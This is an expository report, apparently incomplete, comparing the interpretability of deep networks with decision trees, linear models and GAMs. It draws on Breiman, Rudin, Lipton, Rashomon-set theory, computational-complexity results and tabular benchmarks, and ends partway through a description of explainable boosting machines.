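# Accuracy and interpretability: how deep networks compare with older interpretable models

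## The claim and what it compares

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that turns what is known about a new case into a guess about something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay, what a photograph shows, or how high ozone levels will be tomorrow. Fitting, or training, means adjusting the rule until its outputs come close to the known answers. A flexible enough rule can memorise those answers, so people usually test the model on cases held back from training. Its score on those cases is its predictive accuracy. The simplest measure is percent correct. Another common one is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

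Some models have a reputation for being easy to read. Linear regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant, b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and so on, so a reader can see how far the output moves when one input moves. Logistic regression computes a similar sum, s, and converts it to a probability with the curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in predictions, called leaves. A rule list is a chain of if-then statements read from the top, and a scoring system is a short table of points that a nurse or clerk could add up by hand. These classical models are interpretable by design, meaning that a person can see from their structure how they reach an output, without a second model to explain them. This holds at least while the models are small, and much of the dispute depends on that condition.

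A deep network also consists of weighted sums, but it has thousands to billions of weights, in many layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The weights need not be secret, and anyone who has them could redo the arithmetic, given enough time. But there are far too many for a person to take in, and a single weight rarely stands for anything a person could name. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) distinguishes this kind of "black box", a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, from one that is merely proprietary.

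People usually try to understand a deep network through post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the model's behaviour after training. Feature attribution, for instance, scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. For a photograph, the scores form a heat map over the pixels. Other methods fit a small linear model or tree to the network's outputs, which people can then read in place of the network. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model actually computes, and a clear, plausible explanation can still be unfaithful.

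One reply to the charge that deep networks are opaque is that they are no harder to interpret than older models of equal accuracy. On this view, comparing a deep network with a small tree is unfair because the network is often more accurate. A tree or linear model that matched the network's accuracy would be so large, or need such contrived inputs, that nobody could read it either, while the network comes with tools for explaining it.

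### Accuracy against simplicity

The debate over accuracy and interpretability predates deep learning's success. In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures", Leo Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into those who assume a formula for how the data arose and estimate its weights, and those who treat the mechanism as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well. He estimated that only 2 percent, himself included, belonged to the second group. He argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction, and that simple, interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which grow fifty or a hundred trees on altered versions of the data and combine their predictions by voting, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

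The grades for prediction were based on ten data sets, and the accuracy lost by using the simpler model varied widely among them. On handwritten digits, the forest misclassified 6.2 percent of test cases and the single tree 17.1 percent. On a diabetes data set, the figures were 24.2 and 25.3 percent, a difference that is hardly a reason to give up a readable model.

Breiman then called the choice between accuracy and interpretability the wrong question. He argued that analysts want accurate information about how inputs relate to outcomes, and that a model need not be simple to supply it. His main example was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that every patient survives gives an error of 20.6 percent. Logistic regression on all 19 variables lowered the error to 17.4 percent, and a random forest lowered it to 12.3 percent. Variables 7 and 11 stood out for the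 size of their regression weights, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9 percent, worse than predicting that everyone survives. To find which variables mattered in the forest, Breiman scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the error rose. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3 percent.

In this example, a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model gave better information than the visible weights of a transparent one, so the core of the modern reply already existed in 2001. But the example also gives some support to simple models. Logistic regression on variable 12 alone had an error of 15.7 percent, which was lower than with all 19 variables and not very far from the full forest's error, and a model with one input is about as readable as a model can get. The 15.7 percent is probably too low, because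 Breiman found the variable with the help of data from the same few patients. The forest had helped find a simple model that was nearly as good, which is roughly the use Rudin later allowed for black boxes.

Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at the firm Fair, Isaac, also disagreed at the time. He commented on the essay that an additive scorecard there had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that this was an exception. Rudin (2025) retells the exchange in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* and thinks Hoadley had described the norm.

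In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability: often deep learning predicts best and is hardest to explain, while decision trees are easy to explain but less accurate. The next day the programme manager, David Gunning (2016), showed a chart of this trade-off in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It placed a dozen or so techniques on axes labelled prediction accuracy and "Explainability (notional)", and their positions were not based on measurements. A later article by Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, also calls the graph notional, but says only that there "seems to be" a tension. Another DARPA speaker, Matt Turek, kept the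 word "notional" in his slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, and dated the techniques "circa 2016".

DARPA's programme aimed to find techniques that were more explainable but still performed well, so it did not treat the trade-off as a law. DARPA suggested three routes: change deep networks so that they learn features people can understand, develop other models with a more readable structure, or infer an approximate, explainable model from any black box. Defenders of deep networks rely mostly on the third route.

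Rudin reprinted the chart as an example of blind belief. She calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She argues that when the data are structured and the features meaningful, complex classifiers and much simpler ones often perform about equally well after preprocessing, so for high-stakes decisions people should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Her complaint that the chart wasn't based on data is fair but not very damaging, given the label on the axis. Her question about which models anyone would run to produce it is a stronger objection, because a curve comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would mostly show how much had changed in between.

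Rudin's position is more limited than its slogan suggests. She granted from the start that deep learning had brought major performance gains in computer vision, though she thought some forms of interpretability could be added to vision models without loss. By 2025 she was distinguishing more generally between noisy problems and problems without noise. In noisy problems, such as predicting reoffending or freeway breakdowns, the same inputs can go with different outcomes. In problems without noise, the input determines the answer, as when a model identifies a chair in a photograph. Rudin writes that neural networks dominate problems without noise but "haven't made a dent" on many noisy ones, because noise leaves many models about equally good and some of these are likely to be simple. She also thinks Breiman defined "simple" too narrowly. He had in mind linear models and trees from the 1984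 algorithm CART, which chooses its splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. She would include trees that a modern computer has optimised, and generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up one curve per input and so allow risk to fall with age and then level off. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which models and data people have in mind.

### What counts as understanding a model

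This report has so far used "interpretable" without defining it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for repeatedly doing the same, and found that the word covers several distinct ideas. He separated post-hoc explanation from transparency and distinguished three notions of transparency.

- **Simulatability** applies to the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
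- **Decomposability** applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a fork in a tree stands for "diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- **Algorithmic transparency** applies to the training procedure. For linear models one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, while for deep networks nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem.

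Lipton denied that linear models are strictly more interpretable than deep networks. He agreed that they are more algorithmically transparent, but a linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and one that uses heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable. Deep networks tend to use raw or lightly processed data, so at least their inputs are meaningful. He cited a case from his own research in which linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent networks only by giving up decomposability. A linear model's weights can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. He added that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists could be less transparent than a compact network.

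Lipton's argument is the closest the published literature of the time comes to the reply on behalf of deep networks, but it is weaker. He says that no ranking holds on every notion of interpretability. He does not say that the two kinds of model are equally interpretable, and the networks he calls more transparent than a deep tree are "comparatively compact" ones. He does see a clear advantage for deep networks in some kinds of post-hoc explanation, since they learn rich internal representations that people can visualise or search for similar cases. But he warns in the same paper that tuning explanations to please an audience may produce ones that are plausible but misleading.

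Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, offer better terms for this debate because they assess both models and explanations for accuracy. An analyst who learns about the world from a model can go wrong in two ways. The model may fit the data badly, which is a failure of predictive accuracy, or the explanation may misstate what the model has learned, which is a failure of descriptive accuracy. They define descriptive accuracy, which is close to faithfulness, as the degree to which an interpretation method objectively captures the relationships the model has learned. They also ask for relevancy, which means that an interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem it cares about. A patient and a biologist may need different explanations of the same model.

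In their view, practitioners often face a trade-off between predictive and descriptive accuracy. Constraining a model's form gives consistently high descriptive accuracy but sometimes lowers predictive accuracy on complex data. Explaining a complicated model after training doesn't change its predictions, but the description is likely to be less accurate. They recommend constrained models when the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and post-hoc methods when it is especially complex and only an intricate model predicts reasonably well.

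### Three questions about three models

People who ask whether networks are less interpretable than trees may be asking which model is easier to understand as it stands, which is easier to understand at equal accuracy, or which is on the accuracy-interpretability frontier. A model is on this frontier if nobody can make it more interpretable without losing accuracy, or more accurate without losing interpretability. These three questions can have different answers for the same models.

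In an invented example, a bank wants to predict which loans will go bad, in a market where good and bad loans are equally common. It has a decision tree with 10 leaves that is right on 80 percent of new loans, a deep network that is right on 90 percent, and a tree with 3,000 leaves that is also right on 90 percent. The network comes with a post-hoc explanation, a short set of rules whose output agrees with the network's on 85 percent of loans.

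| | 10-leaf tree | 3,000-leaf tree | Network with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new loans | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Account agrees with the model's output | always | always | on 85% of loans |
| Easiest to understand as it stands | clear winner | exact, but very long | short, but approximate |
| Easiest at 90% accuracy | out of the running | ahead for a single loan | perhaps ahead for a quick overview |
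| On the frontier | yes, unless an equally clear model does better | only until a clearer model reaches 90% | only until a clearer model reaches 90% |

As they stand, the small tree is far easier to interpret. It has nine questions and fits on half a page, while the large one has 2,999 and would fill about sixty pages at fifty questions to the page. Yet if the large tree is well balanced, no single loan needs more than twelve answers, because twelve yes-or-no questions can separate 4,096 cases. The small tree needs up to four. A loan officer can therefore follow the large tree for one applicant, though nobody can hold all of it in mind. Lipton noticed this gap between the size of a tree and the length of one path through it, and suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes.

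Out of 100 loans, the network is right on 90, and the rules agree with it on 85. The number of loans on which the officer gets a right answer with a matching explanation depends on where the 15 disagreements fall. If they all fall on loans the network got right, the number is 75. If they include all ten of the network's mistakes, it is 85. If they are spread evenly across the 100 loans, it is 76 or 77. The small tree, which is its own explanation, gets 80 right, and the large tree gets 90. So the network's ten-point lead in accuracy over the small tree can vanish when only right answers with matching explanations are counted.

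Rudin makes a similar argument about an explanation that agrees with its model 90 percent of the time. Since a tenth of the explanations are wrong, she argues, one cannot trust them or the black box they explain. This conclusion is a little too strong when the explanation is a set of rules with its own output, because the officer can compare the two outputs for each loan and see where the rules fail. Her other objection, that matching outputs do not show matching reasons, is harder to answer. Age and criminal history correlate with race in US data on reoffending, so an explanation that cites race could reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses race. Some of the 85 agreements may also rest on different reasons, and comparing outputs will not reveal which ones.

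Requiring equal accuracy rules out the small tree, leaving the large tree and the network. Which of these is easier to understand depends on the audience, as Murdoch and colleagues would expect. A rejected applicant wants to know about one loan, and the large tree gives an exact path of about twelve conditions. A manager who wants the gist may prefer the network's short rules, even with their errors. But this comparison is unfair to the tree, because methods that infer a simple model from a black box work on any model. The bank could extract short rules from the large tree too and still have the exact paths. With inputs like income and missed payments, the tree seems at least as easy to understand as the network.

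The reply is stronger when the inputs are pixels, because a tree that tests whether pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.3 is not usefully decomposable, however exact its paths are. The example also assumes that the bank has a tree as accurate as the network, and growing one may be impossible. Accuracy can also be equalised at a lower level. If 80 percent is good enough for the bank, a network cut down to that level has to be compared with half a page of questions.

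The frontier also depends on models that the bank does not have yet. If an analyst finds a 30-leaf tree, or a GAM with eight curves, that also reaches 90 percent, both of the bank's current 90 percent models fall off the frontier, whichever was easier to read. When the best known model for a task is opaque, there may be no interpretable model that matches it, or nobody may have found one, and finding one can be a hard computational problem. Rudin criticizes Breiman's grade of B for trees on these grounds, saying that he judged all trees by the ones CART could find.

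People in this debate talk past each other largely because their claims compare different things. Breiman's grades rank existing models, and the reply on behalf of deep networks compares models of equal accuracy. Rudin's "myth" claim is about the frontier, the best accuracy possible at each level of interpretability. Refuting it would require a serious search for a clear model with 90 percent accuracy that failed to find one. A better explanation of the bank's network would not count against it.

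## What theory says about simple models and about explaining complex ones

Before searching for an interpretable model as accurate as the best opaque one, an analyst would benefit from knowing whether such a model is likely to exist. Rudin and her colleagues have approached this question by asking how many different models perform about equally well on a given data set.

### Whether an accurate simple model should exist

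Breiman noticed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, gave the idea a formal definition. Take a class of models F, such as all decision trees of a certain depth, and let L(f) be the error of model f on the training data. The Rashomon set contains every f in F for which

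L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε

where L(best) is the lowest error in the class and ε is the margin that the analyst will tolerate. If error means the share of wrong answers and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the set's share of the whole class.

Simple models usually sit inside a larger class. Scoring systems with a few whole-number weights, for example, are a small part of the class of all linear models. In theory, if the larger class contains many good models, some of them are probably simple. Suppose the larger class has 100,000 models, 1 percent of them good, and the simple models are scattered through it at random. Then a set of 526 simple models will almost certainly include a good one. If only 0.1 percent are good, it takes 5,156 simple models to be as sure. Once the simple class contains a good model, an analyst with enough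 data can search only that class and will get close to the lowest error possible in the larger one.

Semenova and her co-authors also proved a version with more realistic conditions, which doesn't assume that simple models are picked at random. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that error changes smoothly, so models close to a good one are nearly as good. Rudin uses polynomials to illustrate how a complex model can have a simple one nearby. The neighbourhood of a wiggly curve includes smoother curves, and if the neighbourhood is big enough, some of them are polynomials of lower degree. A larger Rashomon set can hold more such neighbourhoods, so it contains more simple models.

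Semenova and colleagues compared five learning methods on 38 data sets from a public repository: logistic regression, single trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. They estimated the Rashomon ratios by sampling hundreds of thousands of trees of depth seven. Wherever the ratio was large, the five methods had training scores within about five percentage points of each other, and their accuracy held up on new cases. But all five also did well on some data sets where the measured ratio was small. Because measuring the ratio is laborious, they suggest running several standard methods instead. If all of them do about equally well, a search for a simple model is probably worthwhile.

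These results are weaker than they look. The experiments used an ε of five percentage points, so a model that is wrong on 15 percent of cases counts as good next to one that is wrong on 10 percent, although it makes 50 percent more mistakes. The "large" ratios were also only about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent. They are this small partly because of the counting method, since a full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves and 2¹²⁸ possible labelings, nearly all of them absurd. But at such ratios the random-scattering argument guarantees nothing in practice, because a simple class would need around 10³⁹ members to have a decent chance of including a good one. The case for a good simple model then depends on simple models lying close to complex ones, and Semenova and her co-authors concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify on real data.

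### What noise does

The group later tried to explain why so many data sets have large Rashomon sets. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes them to noise in the outcomes, which comes partly from events that no data set records, such as whether a released prisoner finds a job.

In their explanation, noise in the labels leads analysts to choose simpler models. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 percent of cases, and someone then flips 20 percent of the labels at random. The model's measured error rises to 26 percent, and the variance of its error, p(1 − p), rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The higher variance makes the training score a worse guide to performance on new cases. Analysts see the gap between the two when they test on held-back data, and they respond by restricting themselves to simpler models. A larger fraction of the models in a simpler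 class is good, so there is a fair chance that an even simpler model will also perform well.

They support the steps of this argument with both proofs and experiments. They proved that variance rises under several kinds of label noise. When they added noise to four data sets, validation on held-back data favoured shallower trees. They proved, under some assumptions, that the Rashomon ratio is larger for shallower trees, and they found the same pattern for trees and linear models across 19 data sets. When they flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 data sets, the number of small trees in the Rashomon set rose on average. For ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, they proved directly that adding noise to the inputs raises the ratio. They acknowledge that, apart from this case, the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

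Rudin describes learning the practical side of this from a project on New York's power grid that began in 2007. Her team had to predict manhole fires and explosions from dispatchers' typed notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression, but the engineers could read the logistic regression. Their comments helped the team find problems in the data and make the predictions more accurate.

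But noise doesn't make a complicated relationship simple. Suppose that, without noise, a network would be wrong on 2 percent of cases and a scorecard on 12 percent. If a fifth of the labels are then flipped at random, their errors become 21.2 and 27.2 percent. Flipping a share ρ of the labels multiplies every difference in error by 1 − 2ρ. This helps explain why more models fit within a fixed margin on noisy data, but the network is still six points ahead. Training scores also become more reliable as data accumulate, because the bound that Semenova and Chen's group use depends on the variance divided by the number of cases. A complex model might therefore still be more accurate on a noisy problem with ten million records. Rudin's statement that neural networks *can't* make a dent on many noisy problems seems to go further than the theorems, which give good reason to expect little loss from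 simple models when outcomes are noisy and data are limited. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin's group itself gives a contrasting case, in which a complicated function generates the labels without any noise.

### Many good models, and none of them readable

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give evidence in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that deep learning also has many equally good solutions. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data but differ in other ways. They trained the same network several times, changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed that sets its starting weights. They then gave the models stress tests, which included scoring subgroups separately, testing on data that differed from the training data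 in a known way, and altering single inputs to see whether the output changed when it shouldn't. Models with equivalent accuracy on ordinary held-back data behaved differently on the stress tests in every application the team studied, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

The retrained models all belong to the Rashomon set of their network class, so that set must contain many models that really differ. But they are all deep networks, and some of the tasks were in computer vision, where there is little noise and Rudin expects the Rashomon effect to be weaker. D'Amour and colleagues did not measure Rashomon ratios, so their results are not a refutation, but they suggest that a task can have many equally good models, none of them simple.

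The study also complicates the comparison between simple and complex models, because models that are equally accurate on held-back data can behave differently in use. A scorecard that is as accurate as a network on that data might do better or worse than the network when the patients change. More encouragingly, D'Amour and colleagues found that requiring a model to rely on credible patterns need not make it less accurate on ordinary tests.

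A more basic gap in the Rashomon argument is that a "simpler" model may still be too big to understand. In the theorems, "simpler" means that the model comes from a smaller class, for instance one with fewer members or polynomials of lower degree. A tree with 1,500 leaves is simpler than one with 3,000, but nobody can hold either in mind. Semenova, Rudin and Parr cite an approximation result for models that cut the input space into N fixed regions and predict a constant in each. When such a model approximates a smooth function of d inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks like N^(−1/d). Halving that error takes four times as many regions with two inputs and 1,024 times as many with ten. So even if a piecewise-constant model comes close enough to a complex one, it may be far too big to read.

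A large Rashomon set is a reason to look for an interpretable model and decent evidence that a model simpler than the current best will be accurate enough. It doesn't show whether the simplest accurate model will fit on an index card. That depends on the data, and the analyst can find out only by searching.

### Interpretability as a constraint

*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) states that once people have agreed on which models count as interpretable, accuracy and interpretability conflict only if none of the accurate models is interpretable. Fazelpour adds that it would be a mistake to assume in advance that none is.

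In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) work out how restricting a learner to interpretable models affects its error. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone can sort the models in a class H into interpretable and not interpretable without looking at the training data, and that the learner then picks the interpretable model with the lowest training error. The chosen model's error on new cases has two parts.

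- **Approximation error** is the lowest error that any model in the class could achieve. A subset of the class cannot do better than the whole, so the restriction leaves this part unchanged or makes it larger.
- **Estimation error** is the extra error that comes from choosing a model on the basis of a limited sample. It is usually smaller for a smaller class, because there are fewer models that could fit the sample by luck, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

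One part of the error can be lower for a simple model while the other is lower for a complex one. In an invented example, a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month. The best possible scorecard is wrong on 14 percent of patients, and the best possible network is wrong on 10 percent. With m past records, the estimation error is 1/√m for scorecards and 3/√m for networks.

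| Past records | Scorecard | Network | Effect of requiring a scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 14 + 5 = 19% | 10 + 15 = 25% | 6 points better |
| 2,500 | 14 + 2 = 16% | 10 + 6 = 16% | none |
| 10,000 | 14 + 1 = 15% | 10 + 3 = 13% | 2 points worse |
| 1,000,000 | 14 + 0.1 = 14.1% | 10 + 0.3 = 10.3% | 3.8 points worse |

A small hospital would find that interpretability improves accuracy, and a national health service would find that it lowers accuracy by almost four points. Both would be right about their own data. If the best scorecard were also wrong on only 10 percent of patients, restricting the choice to scorecards would never reduce accuracy, and with a million records the two kinds of model would be almost equally accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relation between accuracy and interpretability can arise, so conflicting reports need not contradict each other.

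Their analysis also gives a reason why problems without noise might favour networks. The estimation errors in the table shrink with the square root of the sample size, but when a class contains a model that makes almost no mistakes, the error can shrink much faster, with the sample size itself. If the network class in the example had contained a nearly perfect model, and its estimation error had followed 9/m instead of √(9/m), it would have lost about 2 points at 400 records instead of 15. Scorecards could not have gained this way if the best of them was still wrong on 14 percent of patients.

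In practice, an analyst cannot fill in such a table in advance, because nobody knows the best possible error of either class. The general bounds on estimation error describe the worst case, and the model a learner picks may do much better. This limits what one can conclude about deep networks from the number of functions they could represent. The analysis also treats each model as a whole as either interpretable or not, and it leaves out explanations of single predictions and disagreements between audiences.

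This definition of a constraint is broad enough to affect defenders of networks too. Dziugaite and colleagues mention that a network could count as interpretable if a sparse linear model approximates it well, or if people find the image regions that most influence its output sensible. Anyone who requires good post-hoc explanations in this sense is also restricting the choice of models and may also lose accuracy. That risk disappears only if one accepts whatever explanation the most accurate network allows. Fazelpour notes that there is then no trade-off in the choice of model, but there are still doubts about whether the explanation is reliable.

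### The cost of finding a simple model

Finding an accurate, readable model can take too long, even if one exists. Dziugaite and colleagues use an example from learning theory, in which a rule is met if at least one of three conditions holds, and each condition is a list of yes-or-no facts that must all be true. A lender might use such a rule to approve anyone who has a steady job and no missed payments, or owns a house and has savings, or has a guarantor. The rule is easy to read, but under a standard conjecture in computer science, no method that must produce a rule of this form can always learn one in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of facts.

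The problem becomes easy if the learner may write the rule in a different form. Any rule of this kind is equivalent to a long list of requirements that must all hold, each requiring at least one of three facts or their negations to be true. With n facts, there are (2n)³ possible requirements, and a simple algorithm can find a list that fits the data. But with 20 facts there are 64,000 possible requirements, and the resulting list may be unreadable. The guarantee for this method also needs more examples, a number that grows with n³ instead of n. The readable model makes the same predictions and needs less data, but finding it takes more computation.

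Because of results like this, a failed search is weak evidence that no simple model exists. But the result concerns the worst case, and the computation is often manageable for small trees on real tabular data. According to Rudin, current methods can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even on large data sets, and can list every good small tree for a given data set.

### Whether networks are harder to explain in principle

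The results so far concern whether an analyst can avoid a complex model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study how much computation it takes to answer questions about the predictions of models that have already been trained. They call one class of models more interpretable than another for a given question if the question is computationally easier to answer for the first class. Their models have yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. For a bank that has refused a loan, their three main questions would be as follows.

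- **Minimum change.** Would changing at most k facts about the applicant have changed the decision?
- **Minimum sufficient reason.** Is there a set of at most k facts that settles the decision, whatever the other facts are?
- **Counting completions.** If some facts are fixed, how many of the possible combinations of the others lead to approval?

They also considered the easier task of checking whether a proposed set of facts is a sufficient reason. They compared thresholded linear models, networks built from the standard unit max(0, x), and a class of decision diagrams that includes decision trees.

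| Question | Decision diagrams, including trees | Linear models | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which is usually manageable. In NP-complete problems, which include many logic puzzles, the task is to find out whether a solution exists, and nobody knows a polynomial method for any of them. In coNP-complete problems, the task is to confirm that no solution exists. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even for a machine that could solve NP problems instantly. #P-complete problems require counting the solutions,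 which is at least as hard as finding out whether there is one.

Finding the fewest changes that would flip a decision is easy for linear models and trees but can be hard for networks. For a linear model, a computer can rank the facts by how far changing each one would move the total towards the threshold, then change them in that order until the decision flips. For a tree, it can count how many facts would have to change to reach each leaf with the opposite decision, which takes an instant for a tree with 3,000 leaves. Networks have no such shortcut in general, because their weights can encode a logic puzzle, and finding a change that flips the output then means solving the puzzle.

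If the usual conjectures hold, such as that P differs from NP, networks are strictly harder to explain than decision diagrams on all three main questions, and strictly harder than linear models on two. Counting completions is equally hard for networks and linear models. Neither of the older kinds of model is easier to explain overall, since sufficient reasons are easier to find for linear models and completions are easier to count for trees. This fits Lipton's view that no ranking of models holds for every notion of interpretability. Barceló and colleagues also used a finer measure of difficulty to prove that some questions are harder to answer for deeper networks than for shallow ones. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) has since extended this kind of analysis to combinations of several models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) has extended it to additive models.

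These results are the best formal grounds for saying that networks are harder to explain, and they count against the claim that the difference is only one of familiarity. But they don't directly address the reply about equal accuracy, because they measure difficulty relative to the size of the model. For example, a decision tree that outputs yes when an odd number of 30 facts are true needs 2³⁰ leaves, about a billion, since every fact matters on every path. A network can compute the same rule with a single hidden layer of about 30 units. An explanation method that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree helps little when the tree is that large. Few real tasks are like this, but the example shows that one class of models can be easier to explain than another when the two are matched for size, and harder when they are matched for accuracy.

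The results also concern exact answers in the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to analyze. Sometimes an approximate answer is enough. To estimate what share of completions leads to approval, an analyst can try 10,000 random ones and will usually be within one percentage point of the truth, whatever the model. Computing time does not measure how well people understand a model. The table rates linear models well for minimum change, but no loan officer could make sense of one with 10,000 inputs. Barceló and colleagues say they do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability. Their results do not cover feature attribution, which has its own impossibility theorems.

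### Labels, parameters and engineered inputs

In a post outside the academic literature, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the comparison on different grounds. He argues that models built from logic, probability or causal diagrams look interpretable mainly because people have labelled their parts. His example is a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. If one replaces the labels with random strings, the model works exactly as before, but a reader can no longer tell what it is about.

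Wentworth takes interpretability to be the task of connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. Researchers have to test whether a unit in a network responds to trees, and they also have to test whether a node labelled "tree" in a causal model corresponds to trees. The label may only give people false confidence. He concludes that we are no better at solving this problem for the older models than for deep networks.

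In a reply under the post, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agrees with the main point but thinks the title is too strong. In his example, if a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a deep network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously more interpretable. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, people can understand neither, and calling one more interpretable is misleading. He would have preferred a title to the effect that logical and probabilistic systems can also be giant inscrutable messes. Another commenter doubts that probabilistic models would usually need far fewer parameters than networks. On this view, flexible probabilistic models need about as many, except when people already understand the process well, as in some physics experiments, or when the data are too noisy to support more than a simple model. The second exception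 is close to what Rudin's group says about noise.

Byrnes's reply seems right, and the answer to it affects large models much more than small ones. Wentworth's argument also does not fit the classical models well. In a small tree or a scorecard, every label belongs to an input. The label "age" refers to recorded ages, which a loan officer can check against the applicant's file. Labels on inputs can mislead, as when a column called "crime" records arrests, but a network that uses the same column has the same problem. The network also has thousands of unnamed internal units, while the tree has no internal quantities to name. Wentworth's argument is much stronger against models that learn hidden variables from data, and strongest against very large ones. It gives a good reason not to assume that replacing a deep network with a huge causal or logical system would produce an understandable model.

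Lipton's point that linear models may need heavily engineered inputs to match deep networks is more of a problem for the classical models. The long list of requirements in the lending example is an extreme case. It is one of the simplest kinds of model, a set of conditions that must all hold, but the conditions come from 64,000 engineered combinations of the original 20 facts. Counting only the final model's weights or rules would miss most of its complexity.

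But Lipton's point helps the case for deep networks less than it may appear to. A network does its own feature engineering in its hidden layers, and nobody has written down what those features are. An engineered input at least has a formula that someone chose, and some of these inputs, such as the change in a patient's heart rate over six hours, are clear to a doctor. Lipton also gave only one case as evidence. How often classical models need obscure inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks is an empirical question, and it probably differs between a table of medical measurements and a photograph.

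## Benchmarks on data tables

Interpretable models are most likely to match the accuracy of opaque ones on data tables. Each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a feature someone chose to record, such as age or income. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out that swapping two columns loses no information, whereas images and sentences depend on the order of their pixels and words. Deep networks for images and text build their features from neighbouring pixels and words. The order of a table's columns carries no such information, and the table's designer has already done much of the work of choosing features, so a model that treats each column separately loses less accuracy on tables than on images or text. This applies only if the columns mean something, since a table of a thousand unnamed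 sensor readings is no easier to understand than a photograph.

### How a generalized additive model predicts

A GAM with pairwise terms has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, and each fᵢ is a curve for one column. If the outcome is a quantity, g usually leaves E[y] unchanged. If the outcome is yes or no, g converts the probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Linear and logistic regression are the special cases in which every curve is a straight line. The last sum is optional and covers only selected pairs of columns. Each fᵢⱼ is a surface, which people usually plot as a heat map.

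Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are the best-known modern GAMs. The software learns the curves in five steps.

1. It sorts the values of each column into bins and starts with every curve flat at zero.
2. It fits a very small decision tree to the model's current errors, using one column only, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that column's curve.
3. It moves to the next column and does the same, and it keeps cycling through the table, often for thousands of rounds.
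4. It repeats the process on different random samples of the rows and averages the resulting curves.
5. It ranks pairs of columns by how much each would reduce the remaining error, keeps the best ones, and learns a surface for each in the same way.

Adding up the trees' outputs gives one number per bin, so each curve is a lookup table that people can plot instead of reading the trees.

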